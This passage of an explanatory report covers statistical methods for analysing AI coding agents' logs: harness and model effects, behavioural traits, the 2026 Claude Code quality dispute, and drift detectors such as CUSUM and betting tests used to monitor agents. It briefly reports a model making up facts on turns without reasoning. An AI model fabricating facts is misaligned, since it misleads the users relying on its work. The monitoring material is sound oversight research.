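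The simple file tools made success more repeatable, mainly for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models. Its estimated chance of solving a task nine times in nine attempts was 2.0% with the command line alone and 9.4% with the simple tools, given as a "4.7×" improvement in the paper's summary. The two stronger models improved by only 1 to 3 percentage points on similar measures.

The agents took 41.6% fewer steps with Python but did not necessarily do 41.6% less work, because one block of Python can search a repository, edit a file and run a test, which would take three separate calls with other tools. This makes action counts hard to compare between harnesses that package actions differently.

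Xu and colleagues chose the tools and kept the models and tasks fixed, so their evidence of cause and effect is stronger than that from any of the leaderboard comparisons. However, their main experiment covered only bug fixing and involved no users.

### Signals that change their meaning

Context can also affect what an action indicates about success. Many researchers look for warning signs, such as a high rate of errors, in one harness and recommend that developers watch for them. Ma and colleagues tested whether these signs mean the same thing in other harnesses.

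For each configuration, they compared every solved run with every failed one. Take the share of these pairs in which the solved run had the lower error rate, and subtract the share in which the failed run did. The result is the rank-biserial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if fewer errors go with success. The researchers calculated it for 119 configurations and 13 measures of behaviour, including these:

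| Measure | Configurations where a lower value went with success | Configurations where a higher value went with success |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 111 | 4 |
| Share of actions that explore | 61 | 44 |
| Error rate | 47 | 48 |
| Share of actions that test | 29 | 55 |

A separate check of the popular rule that agents should run a test after changing code also gave mixed results. Following the rule was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33. The agents in these runs had full access to the tests, which may have given them less reason to run any.

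Ma and colleagues suggest that errors mean different things in different workflows. In a harness built around quick cycles of editing and testing, errors may show that the agent is persisting with a repair, whereas in one that encourages long exploration, they may show that it is lost. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly.

Chance could also explain part of the even split for error rate. If errors had nothing to do with success in any configuration, about half of the estimates would still fall above zero and half below. The estimates varied about three times as much as sampling error would predict, so chance isn't the whole explanation. But the figures of 47 and 48 include configurations whose true effect may be close to zero, so they probably overstate how often the relationship between errors and success changes direction.

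The researchers then asked whether the harness or the model family better explained the differences between configurations. The clearest case was run length. Shorter runs were more likely to succeed in almost every configuration, but the strength of this link varied a great deal. The harness explained 64% of the variation in the link's strength, and the model family explained 10%.

With 43 harnesses and only 119 configurations, even meaningless labels would seem to explain some of the variation. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the harness names at random, the names still explained 33% of the variation on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle in twenty. The real names explain well above this range for run length, but only 35.5% for error rate, which is within the range that shuffled names produced. The evidence that the meaning of errors varies is therefore much stronger than the evidence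 that harnesses are the reason.

Other explanations are possible. Most of the harnesses had run with only one family of models, so the harness's effect is hard to separate from the model's. The configurations also solved different subsets of the tasks, and a sign that predicts failure on easy bugs might not predict it on hard ones. The practical lesson for developers is still to check a warning sign against the agent's past runs before acting on it.

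### Traits that remain after adjustment

Statistical adjustment is another way to separate the model's influence from that of its surroundings. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used it to look for traits, meaning tendencies that a model shows across many tasks and that distinguish it from other models. Their 345,667 runs all came from 21 public benchmarks, not from deployed agents, although they describe the data as "real-world". They analysed a sample of 27,803 runs, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 categories of task.

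The researchers computed 318 features for each run. Of these, 211 describe what the agent did, such as how often it planned or what tended to follow planning. A language model labelled the agent's text and tool calls for these features, using the ten groups of Act-ONOMY, the level of that taxonomy at which human labellers agree well. The other 107 features describe the agent's language, based on a standard dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories.

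For each feature, Zhao and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

*y*ᵢ = *μ* + *α*(task) + *β*(harness) + *γ*(model) + *e*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the value of the feature in run *i*, and *μ* is a baseline. The terms *α* and *β* are the amounts by which the run's task category and harness raise or lower the value. They are fixed effects, which the method estimates separately for each category and harness. The term *γ* is a random effect, so the method treats the differences between models as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The term *e*ᵢ is the part of the value that the other terms don't account for.

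The equation needs the model term, *γ*, even though the aim is to remove the other two terms. Suppose one harness runs mostly with a talkative model. Without *γ*, the method would attribute the talkativeness to the harness and subtract it, erasing the trait the researchers were looking for. They also discarded any harness that had run with only one model, because no calculation could separate the harness's effect from the model's.

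The adjusted value of a feature is

*y*ᵢ(adjusted) = *y*ᵢ − (*α* + *β*) + *c*

where *c* is the average of *α* + *β* over all runs, added back so that the overall mean stays the same. Suppose 60% of the actions in a run are reads. If its task category raises the share by 20 percentage points, its harness raises it by 10, and the average of these combined effects is 12, the adjusted share is 60 − 30 + 12, or 42%.

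Adjusted features then had to pass three filters:

| Filter | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Split each model's runs on a task category in half and correlate the averages of the two halves (with a correction for the smaller samples) | At least 0.7 |
| Consistency | Correlate the models' averages on one task category with their averages on another, for every pair of categories with at least four models in common | At least 0.3 on average |
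| Discriminability | Divide the variance between models by the total of that variance and the variance between runs of the same model | At least 0.10 |

The stability filter removes features that depend on a few unusual runs, and the consistency filter removes features that separate models on some tasks but not others. The last filter removes features that hardly differ between models. Only 79 of the 318 features passed all three filters.

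Zhao and colleagues next used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why many features rise and fall together. They found two dimensions of action, which they named planful and deliberate, and four of language, which they named talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful models, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were the least energetic.

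These names are stronger than the statistics justify. A feature could pass the last filter even if 90% of its remaining variance was between runs of the same model. A trait based on such features may describe a model's average over many runs fairly well but be of little use for predicting its next run. The names are the researchers' interpretations of groups of features, much as analysts name the states of a hidden Markov model. The models' answers to personality questionnaires did not predict the traits either. Across models, the correlation between scores for extraversion and for the energetic factor was just 0.07.

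The adjustment also has limits. It subtracts the same amount for a given harness for every model, but Xu and colleagues found that the same tools helped one model much more than the others. An extra term for each combination of model and harness could allow for this, but would require many runs of every combination. The adjustment for task works by category, so it doesn't correct for one model's runs including harder bugs than another's. The language features may also depend on how much of its reasoning each model reveals, which the equation doesn't include.

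### Ways to compare like with like

An analyst who suspects that context is distorting a comparison has several remedies, each with its own requirements.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse each context separately | A label for the context of every run, and enough runs in each context | Several kinds of label together leave few runs in each group |
| Reweight to a fixed mix | The same labels, and every context present in both sets of runs | A context with few runs can dominate the result |
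| Fit a mixed-effects model | Labels, and models that appear in several harnesses and kinds of task | It can miss effects that depend on a particular combination |
| Match the tasks | Agents that have attempted the same tasks | Real users seldom set two agents the same task |

The simplest remedy is to analyse each context separately. In the example of reads and edits, this shows that neither kind of work has changed. Separate analysis becomes impractical as the number of contexts grows. Five kinds of task, four harnesses and ten models make 200 combinations, so 2,000 runs would average only ten per combination.

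Reweighting averages the ratios for each kind of work into a single figure, using the same weights for every period. With debugging and routine code weighted at half each, the example gives 3.5 reads per edit in both March and April, which is correct, since the agent hasn't changed. With the new version that reads more in both kinds of work, the April figure rises to 4.25, while the raw ratio falls to 2.6. The analyst chooses the weights, and different weights would give a different figure. If April contained only four debugging sessions, their ratio would still count for half of the average, so the result would be unreliable.

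A mixed-effects model makes better use of small groups because it estimates a harness's effect from all its runs at once. Ordinary regression uses the same idea. When Anthropic applied regression to real sessions, much of the apparent gap between novices and experts in actions per prompt disappeared.

Comparing agents on the same tasks removes differences in the work without having to model them. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of configurations that used the same harness and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. They compared each pair's configurations task by task on six measures, such as the number of actions and the number of tests run. In 58 of the 60 pairs, the two configurations differed clearly on at least three measures.

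The researchers also checked how often such differences arise by chance. They split the repeated runs of a single configuration into two halves and compared them as if they came from different agents. The halves differed on at least one of the six measures 31% of the time, but on three or more only 0.8% of the time. This check is worth copying because it shows that a difference on just one measure is weak evidence that two agents differ, even when the tasks match perfectly.

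Operators can rarely compare matching tasks in a log of real use because users bring whatever work they have. Operators can also run a fixed set of test tasks, but that comparison leaves out real users.

The first three remedies also depend on where the labels come from. Suppose an analyst who lacks the users' requests labels a session as debugging whenever it contains more than three reads per edit. If the agent starts to read more while writing routine code, some of those sessions will count as debugging, and the change may not show properly in either group's average. Task labels should come from something fixed before the agent acted, such as the user's request.

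None of these methods can adjust for context that the log omits. The Copilot traces, for example, contain no prompts, so an analyst couldn't reliably separate debugging from routine coding. If reads per edit fell from 5.0 to 2.0, those logs wouldn't show whether users had brought easier work or the agent had stopped reading the code before changing it.

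## How agents' behaviour changes over time

Transition matrices and ordinary hidden Markov models use one fixed set of probabilities for a whole log. Behaviour is stationary if the actual probabilities stay the same over time, and non-stationary if they change. Time can be measured in steps, which are counted afresh in each run, or by the calendar, which continues across runs.

Let *a* be the next action, *h* the part of the agent's history that the analyst's model uses (often just the previous action), *c* the recorded context, *s* the step number and *d* the date. Behaviour is stationary if

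*p*(*a* | *h*, *c*, *s*, *d*) = *p*(*a* | *h*, *c*)

for every step and date. An agent can be stationary by one clock and not by the other. For example, a coding agent that always investigates first and edits later changes within every run, but may work in exactly the same way in June as in March.

The step number and the date do not themselves change an agent's behaviour. If *h* and *c* included everything that affects the agent, adding the step number or the date would not improve the prediction. A change over time therefore means that something not included in *h* or *c* has changed, and it is hard to find out what.

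An agent's mix of actions can shift during a run even when its behaviour is stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose an agent starts every run with a read. After that, it repeats its previous kind of action 80% of the time and otherwise switches between reading and editing. Reads make up 100% of first calls, 80% of second calls, 68% of third calls and 61% of fourth calls, and their share eventually settles at 50%. The mix changes only because every run starts with a read.

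### Sources of change

| Source | Clock | Possible effect on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the task | Steps | Searches and reads give way to edits and tests |
| A filling context window | Steps | The harness compacts the conversation, and the agent rereads files |
| A new model | Calendar | The agent makes the same transitions at different rates |
| A changed default in the harness | Calendar | The agent reasons more or less before each call |
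| Changed tools | Calendar | The same work appears under other names or in fewer calls |
| Users who learn or bring other work | Calendar | Turns get longer, or the mix of tasks shifts |

The context window matters more for some products than for others. SyFI TraceLab, the website of the TraceLab project, counts a compaction when the context shrinks by at least 64,000 tokens near its peak and doesn't quickly grow back. By this measure, 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions had at least one compaction. The affected Codex sessions averaged about four each, so using a model with fixed probabilities is riskier for long Codex sessions.

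Some harness updates change the log even when the agent makes the same choices. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists an update that moves certain tool calls to the background as soon as they start. Calls that used to follow one another may now overlap, which could change the transition matrix.

### Narrowing tool use on a benchmark

Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, the work of an independent developer, measures how agents' tool use changes within a run. The 1,960 runs come from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline, and used two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of the 812 runs with at least eight tool calls, the developer took the entropy of the tool names in the first four calls and subtracted the entropy of those in the last four. A positive result means that the agent ended with a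 narrower mix of tools than it started with.

Entropy fell by at least 0.43 bits in 39.8% of the runs, which Aegis calls a collapse, and by at least 0.72 bits in 12.1%. (Aegis gives these thresholds as 0.3 and 0.5 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms.)

Four calls are far too few to measure entropy well, because the measured entropy can take only five values. The last column below gives the probability of each value for an agent that always picks among four tools with equal probability, so its behaviour never changes.

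| Calls in the window | Entropy (bits) | Chance for a steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four different tools | 2.00 | 9% |
| One tool twice, two others once | 1.50 | 56% |
| Two tools twice each | 1.00 | 14% |
| One tool three times, another once | 0.81 | 19% |
| One tool four times | 0 | 2% |

This steady agent would count as collapsing in about 28% of runs, and its entropy would rise by at least the same amount in another 28%. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o counted as collapsing in 28.1% of runs and Claude in 48.2%. Real agents don't pick evenly among four tools, so 28% isn't the true chance rate for tau-bench. Shuffling the calls within each run would give a better baseline, but Aegis doesn't report that comparison.

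The small window affects a second finding. In most runs the drop was either near zero or around 0.6 bits, and Aegis concludes that agents either keep using a variety of tools or "fall off a cliff". But the only possible drop between zero and 0.5 bits is 0.19 bits, so the results would have a gap there even if agents narrowed their tool use gradually. A single repeated call can cause a drop of 0.5 bits.

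The average drop is better evidence, because for a steady agent the rises and falls would cancel out. It was about zero in runs of eight calls and about 0.87 bits in runs of 26 or more, so tool use does seem to have narrowed in the long runs.

However, narrowing may just be normal progress. A customer-service agent has to identify the customer and find the order before it can arrange an exchange, and Aegis acknowledges that such tasks reward settling on a few tools. In its most extreme example, GPT-4o started with four different tools and ended by looking up order details four times. Aegis calls this a loop, but its measure uses only tool names, so it can't show whether the agent was repeating itself or checking four different orders.

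The measure can also miss a complete change of activity. Aegis gives one run as an example of stable behaviour because both windows have an entropy of 1.5 bits. In the first window, the agent looked up the user and an order. In the last, it looked up a product, used a tool for writing down its thoughts and exchanged an item. The two windows share no tools, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit, the maximum.

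### Fewer reads per edit in Claude Code

A 2026 dispute about Claude Code shows how hard it is to explain a change over calendar time, even with detailed logs of real use. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on the product's GitHub page on 2 April. The complaint, issue 42796, claimed that February updates had made Claude Code unusable for complex engineering.

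Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) from logs that seem to belong to one developer, Ben Vanik, who published the text. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* instead described the evidence as the company's analysis.

Vanik's 6,852 session files run from 30 January to 1 April and contain 234,760 tool calls from four systems-programming projects. He writes that most of his January logs were missing because Claude had deleted them.

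The main measure was the number of file reads per edit. It fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.8 in the period up to 7 March, and then to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same three periods, the share of edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 24.2% and then 33.7%. The weekly figures give a clearer picture of the timing:

| Week starting | Reads per edit | Changes to Claude Code |
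|---|---|---|
| 26 January (logs start on the 30th) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | With Opus 4.6, the model decides how long to reason |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default reasoning effort drops from high to medium; logs start to omit reasoning |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Logs omit all reasoning by the 12th |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | A bug starts to delete earlier reasoning from some sessions |
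| 30 March (logs end on 1 April) | 1.6 | |

The analysis attributes the decline to shallower reasoning and highlights the change that removed reasoning from the logs. That change can't have caused most of the decline, because it began on 5 March, when the ratio had already fallen to about 3.

The signature attached to each block of reasoning gives better evidence on timing. Where the logs held both the signature and the reasoning text, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97, so signature length gives a fair estimate of how much reasoning the model wrote. The estimated median reasoning length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, roughly when reads per edit fell.

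One widely reported figure is much weaker evidence. Vanik used a script that detects phrases such as "good stopping point" and forces the agent to continue. The analysis reports 173 detections from 8 March onward and none before, and TechRadar presented this as a sign of decline. But according to the analysis, the script had been unnecessary earlier, so the zero may only mean that it wasn't yet running. The published breakdowns add up to 149 by category and 176 by date, not 173. The script also changes the behaviour it measures, because it makes the agent keep working.

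### What Anthropic confirmed

Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, replied on the issue and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He wrote that omitting the reasoning affected only what users could see, not the reasoning itself. But he named two other changes that would have affected the length of the reasoning. On 9 February, Claude Code began letting Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason on each turn, a feature called adaptive thinking. On 3 March, the default effort changed to medium.

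Cherny later read five transcripts from another dissatisfied user, whose effort setting was already high. The model had made up facts on turns where it produced no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This suggests adaptive thinking could go wrong, but the user had chosen the sessions because they were bad, so they don't show how often it happened.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced users' complaints to three changes:

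- **Lower default effort.** Anthropic dates this to 4 March and reversed it on 7 April.
- **Lost reasoning.** From 26 March, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The harness was meant to clear old reasoning once but did so on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- **Shorter messages.** On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

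Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code got worse for some users and that its own tests at first failed to reproduce the problem. But the three changes it lists as causes don't explain the fall in reads per edit in Vanik's logs. That ratio had roughly halved by the week of 16 February, before any of the changes, and the logs end before the third. The introduction of adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but Anthropic doesn't include it among the causes.

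The settings are also in dispute. According to *The Claude Code Nerf*, a commentary on the case, Laurenzo answered that her team had already been using maximum effort and that it hadn't helped. A user who claimed to have written the report said in the discussion below bcherny's post that adaptive thinking had also been off. If both settings applied throughout and worked as described, neither of Cherny's two changes would explain the decline. The published figures can't be used to test this because they aren't broken down by setting.

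### Whether the work had changed

A different mix of work could also have lowered the ratio, and there are clear signs that Vanik's work changed. The first, "good" period had 72 edits to unread files, 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits in two weeks. The same calculation gives about 14,400 edits over the next 23 days, so edits per day rose more than sevenfold.

Vanik attributes part of the growth to a deliberate expansion. One to three sessions ran at a time in February, and between five and more than ten in early March, spread over ten projects. Vanik also reports that sub-agents made 26% of the requests to the model in March, partly to do research for other agents, but doesn't say whether the ratio includes files that the sub-agents read. If it doesn't, delegating reading to sub-agents would make the main agent look careless.

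Going by the dates given, the expansion came too late to explain the mid-February fall. But the projects could also have moved from investigating old code to writing new code. The largest drop in the table, from 21.8 to 6.3 reads per edit, happened within the analysis's "good" period. Although the first figure covers only three days, the drop suggests that the ratio can vary threefold without anyone noticing a decline in quality.

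The difference between the earliest sessions and later weeks may also partly reflect a change of model, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and the earliest sessions must have used another model. Lower effort alone seems unlikely to explain the changed mix of actions. In Badertdinov and Golubev's benchmark runs, a later Claude model's share of reads barely changed with effort, whereas the share in Vanik's logs fell from 46.5% to 31.0%.

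Vanik may still have been right about the quality of the work. He interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the third, which is good evidence that he became less satisfied with it. The logs show that his agent read much less per edit. Finding out why would have required comparing similar tasks and separating the results by model, effort setting and project.

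### Longer turns

Anthropic's autonomy study covers all interactive use of Claude Code, so one developer's change of project can't distort the results much. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

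The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, each release would have produced a sharp jump. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent more and gave it harder tasks, and that the product itself improved.

But a new model can also produce a smooth rise, because users may switch to it gradually and take weeks to discover which longer tasks it can handle. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which turns a sudden jump into a week-long slope. A smooth rise is therefore evidence against an immediate effect of each release, but it doesn't show that users mattered more than models.

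The longest turns could become longer even if neither occasional nor heavy users' turns changed in length. Suppose occasional users never have turns of more than 20 minutes, while 10% of heavy users' turns exceed 25 minutes and 5% exceed 45. If heavy users account for 1% of all turns, one turn in a thousand exceeds 25 minutes. If their share grows to 2%, one turn in a thousand exceeds 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile rises from 25 to 45 minutes only because heavy users make up more of the traffic.

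An influx of new users would have the opposite effect. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. It also suggests that people returned from hobby projects to more limited work tasks after the holidays.

Anthropic's evidence that users learn has a similar weakness. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but people who disliked working this way may have stopped using the product before they gained much experience. Following the same people over time would distinguish learning from this selection effect.

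When Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models and more experienced users may both have contributed to these changes.

Turn length in the same chart recovered from its dip when Opus 4.6 came out, and Latent Space, an AI newsletter, sees a connection between the two. That would weaken the claim that releases made no visible difference. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort as the default, and some users found that it reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Turns could therefore have become longer without the agent doing more work. Counting the tool calls in the longest turns would help distinguish longer reasoning from more work, but Anthropic reports the trend only in minutes.

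## Methods for behaviour that changes

Anthropic's chart of turn lengths showed a seven-day average, which is a simple moving window. The analyst calculates a figure from recent data only and recalculates it as new data arrive. This works for any measure, including a transition matrix, although a matrix needs far more data per window than a single rate does.

A longer window reduces noise but takes longer to show a change. Take the share of an agent's edits that are blind, meaning that the agent changes a file without first reading it. If the true share is 10% and the edits are independent, the share in a window of *W* edits has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / *W*), which is 6.7 percentage points for 20 edits, 3.0 for 100 and 1.3 for 500. If the true share then jumps to 30%, the average takes half a window to rise halfway, which is 10 edits for a 20-edit window and 250 for a 500-edit window.

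Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest change that a window can reliably detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it is

*δ* ≥ (1.64*σ*₀ + 0.84*σ*₁) / √(*mW*)

Here *δ* is the change in the rate, *m* is the number of sessions the analyst pools, and *W* is the number of observations from each session. The terms *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the rates before and after the change. By this formula, a rise in blind edits from 10% to 30% takes about 20 edits to detect, while a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 250.

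These figures are for a single check. An analyst who makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. In Şenol's example, a model answers 80% of the questions in a dialogue correctly and the window covers 20 turns. The smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one check, but 38 if the analyst checks at 67 different turns and divides the 5% false-alarm chance among them. Pooling six dialogues lowers the smallest detectable drop from 38 points to 15, and pooling 18 lowers it to 9. Pooling works when all the sessions change at the same time, as they might after a model update, but it is less useful if each session changes at a different step.

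### Adding up the evidence

A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) keeps a running total of the evidence for a particular change. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when agents should discard stored memories, traces the test to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. The total after observation *i* is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *Z*ᵢ)

where *Z*ᵢ is the logarithm of how much more likely the observation is after the change than before it. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

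For blind edits, let the expected rate be 0.10 and the rate to detect 0.30. A blind edit then adds ln(0.30 / 0.10), or 1.10. Any other edit adds ln(0.70 / 0.90), which is −0.25. With a threshold of 3, the following sequence raises an alarm at the sixth edit:

| Edit | Blind? | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | no | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | no | −0.25 | 0.85 |
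| 5 | yes | +1.10 | 1.95 |
| 6 | yes | +1.10 | 3.05 |

The total never goes below zero, so a long stretch of good behaviour can't build up credit that would hide a later change.

If the edits are independent and the true rate stays at 10%, this test raises a false alarm about once every 230 edits. It takes about 16 edits to detect a jump to 30%. An operator whose agents make thousands of edits a day would want a higher threshold. Raising it to 5 makes false alarms about seven times less frequent, but detection takes about 13 edits longer.

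The test is tuned to detect a change of one size, and it depends on a correct baseline. A rise to 15% would take about 75 edits to trigger an alarm, because the total tends to climb only when the true rate is above about 19%. If the ordinary rate were actually 20%, the test would raise a false alarm about every 35 edits.

Şenol's experiments show that a baseline can be hard to establish. They used test dialogues of 100 turns, without tool calls, in which a model kept track of something like a budget or a warehouse's stock. When the model saw the whole conversation, its accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, before any detector could estimate normal accuracy. In other dialogues, the model saw a correct summary instead of the conversation, so that only the planned changes in difficulty remained. In these dialogues, a CUSUM with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini detected 14 of 18 changes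 in Llama-3 70B's accuracy but raised alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues with no planned change.

Those tests had an answer key, which an operator seldom has. None of the measures that work without correct answers gave a reliable early warning. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. A detector watching for a fall in similarity would have missed this decline at any threshold.

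*CURA* (2026) applies CUSUM to agents that operate a computer. It combines signals such as effort, written reasoning and changes on the screen into a running risk score. The researchers calibrated the score on successful runs and used 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Evidence from the planning stage alone, before the agent had taken any action, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.74. Some of the measured risk therefore probably comes from the task or the plan rather than from a change during the run.

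### When blind edits come in clusters

The estimate of one false alarm per 230 edits assumes that each edit is independent of the one before, which is unlikely within a session. For example, if a user asks an agent to rename a function across a project, the agent may search for the name and then change ten files without opening any of them.

Suppose one session in ten is a renaming job with ten blind edits, and the rest have ten edits each, none of them blind. The overall rate is exactly the expected 10%, but the total passes 3 at the third edit of every renaming session. The first false alarm now comes after about 93 edits on average. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy because ten blind edits add 11 to the total, and a test with a threshold above 11 would take about 70 edits to detect a real jump to 30%.

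Scoring whole sessions works better. The analyst could count a session as a "yes" if more than half of its edits are blind. One session in ten normally qualifies, and the change to detect is a jump to three in ten, so the same scores of 1.10 and −0.25 apply. A renaming session now adds 1.10 however many files it touches, and false alarms come about once every 230 sessions. But detection takes about 16 sessions, or 160 edits. Sessions can also cluster, for example when one developer spends a week renaming things, and the analyst may then have to score each user or project instead.

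Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues in general terms for treating a whole history of interactions as the unit of analysis. Consecutive observations are rarely independent, because users react to earlier replies and tool results enter later prompts. Xie presents no data, but the argument applies even more strongly to an agent that makes many calls per request.

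Another remedy is to take the threshold from real runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this to stop failing runs early without stopping many successful ones. The method calculates a risk statistic at every step of each successful run in a calibration set and records the highest value from each run. It then sets a threshold that few of these maximums exceed. The maximums already reflect any clustering within runs, so the threshold allows for it. The method needs at least 59 successful calibration runs to give 95% confidence that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger a false alarm.

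Sadhuka and colleagues report that their method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives they tried, across six datasets and three agents. On one dataset, an agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The threshold is valid only for runs like those in the calibration set. If a new model version changes how successful runs look, the operator has to calibrate again.

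### Finding changes in a finished log

An analyst who wants to know when an agent changed, and doesn't need a live warning, can use the whole log at once. Offline segmentation divides the log into stretches with a constant rate and chooses the boundaries that give the lowest total of

(squared deviations from each segment's average) + *β* × (number of change points)

The penalty *β* is necessary because extra boundaries, like extra hidden states, can always improve the fit.

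For example, an agent makes 100 edits a week. Over eight weeks, the percentages of blind edits are 9, 12, 10, 11, 28, 31, 33 and 27. With no change point, the squared deviations add up to 769. One change point after week 4 reduces the sum to 28, the best two change points reduce it to 18, and the best three reduce it to 7. With a penalty of 50 per change point, one change point has the lowest total, at 78. With a penalty of 5, three change points have the lowest total, but two of them only reflect ordinary variation between weeks.

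A common choice for the penalty *β* is 2*σ*² ln *n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *σ*² is the variance of one observation around its true value. Sampling error alone gives the weekly figures a variance between 9 and 21, so *β* should be between 37 and 87. Clustered edits would increase the variance, and *β* should increase with it.

Segmentation represents every change as a step. If the true rate rose by two points every week, the method would produce a series of steps whose dates didn't mark any sudden change. Even when a step is real, its date is easy to over-interpret. A product updated weekly will have an update within a few days of any change point, and in the Claude Code dispute several changes fell within a few weeks of each other.

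### Tracking the time since the last change

Bayesian online detection gives a probability for each possible time since the last change, and updates these probabilities after every observation. The analyst first decides how often to expect a change, such as once in 100 edits, so that the chance *H* of a change just before any given edit is 0.01. If *w*(*r*) is the current probability that the last change was *r* edits ago, the next edit gives two kinds of weight:

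- for no change, *w*(*r*) × (1 − *H*) × *q*(*r*)
- for a change just before this edit, *H* × *q*(0)

Here *q*(*r*) is the probability of what the agent did, given only the *r* edits since the last change. If *b* of those edits were blind and every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of another blind edit is (*b* + 1) / (*r* + 2). Dividing the weights by their sum turns them back into probabilities.

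Suppose the analyst is certain that nothing changed during the last 100 edits, ten of which were blind. The agent then makes three blind edits in a row. The probability of a recent change rises to 4%, then 24%, then 66%, and the change most likely began three edits ago. If the next edit isn't blind, the probability falls to 32%. The CUSUM would have raised an alarm at the third blind edit, with a total of 3.30.

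A probability that can fall again is useful for deciding whether to investigate now or wait for a few more edits. But it depends on the analyst's assumptions about how often changes occur and what new behaviour might look like. It also has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, and clustered edits distort it the same way they distort CUSUM.

### Testing by betting

Repeated checking creates false alarms because an ordinary significance test is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which deals with software that follows objects in video, explains that stopping as soon as a result looks significant inflates the error rate. Testing by betting avoids this. The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that behaviour has changed:

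*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ*r*ₜ)

where *E*ₜ is the wealth after observation *t*, *r*ₜ is the return on the bet, and *λ*ₜ is the size of the stake. The expected return must be zero or less if nothing has changed, and the stake must be small enough that wealth can't become negative. Under those conditions, large gains are unlikely without a real change. Ville's inequality makes this precise:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

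With *α* = 0.05, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the analyst checks after every observation forever.

A fair bet could triple the wealth after each blind edit and multiply it by 7/9 after any other edit. At the expected rate of blind edits, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. The CUSUM scores, 1.10 and −0.25, are the logarithms of 3 and 7/9. On the six edits in the CUSUM example, the wealth grows to 12.7, which is below 20. The CUSUM raised an alarm because it effectively started a new bet after the first two edits, which were ordinary, while the single bet had already lost money on them.

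That loss becomes serious if a change comes late. After 100 ordinary edits, the wealth would typically have shrunk to about 0.00001, and the test would need about 95 edits at the new rate to bring it up to 20. A bet started at the moment of the change would need only about 20 edits. Since nobody knows that moment, the analyst can start a new bet with 1 unit at every step and add up the wealth of all the bets. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/*α* observations before a false alarm, which is only 20 observations if the alarm is set at a wealth of 20. The true average can be much higher. The CUSUM with a threshold of 3 has the same bound but averages about 230.

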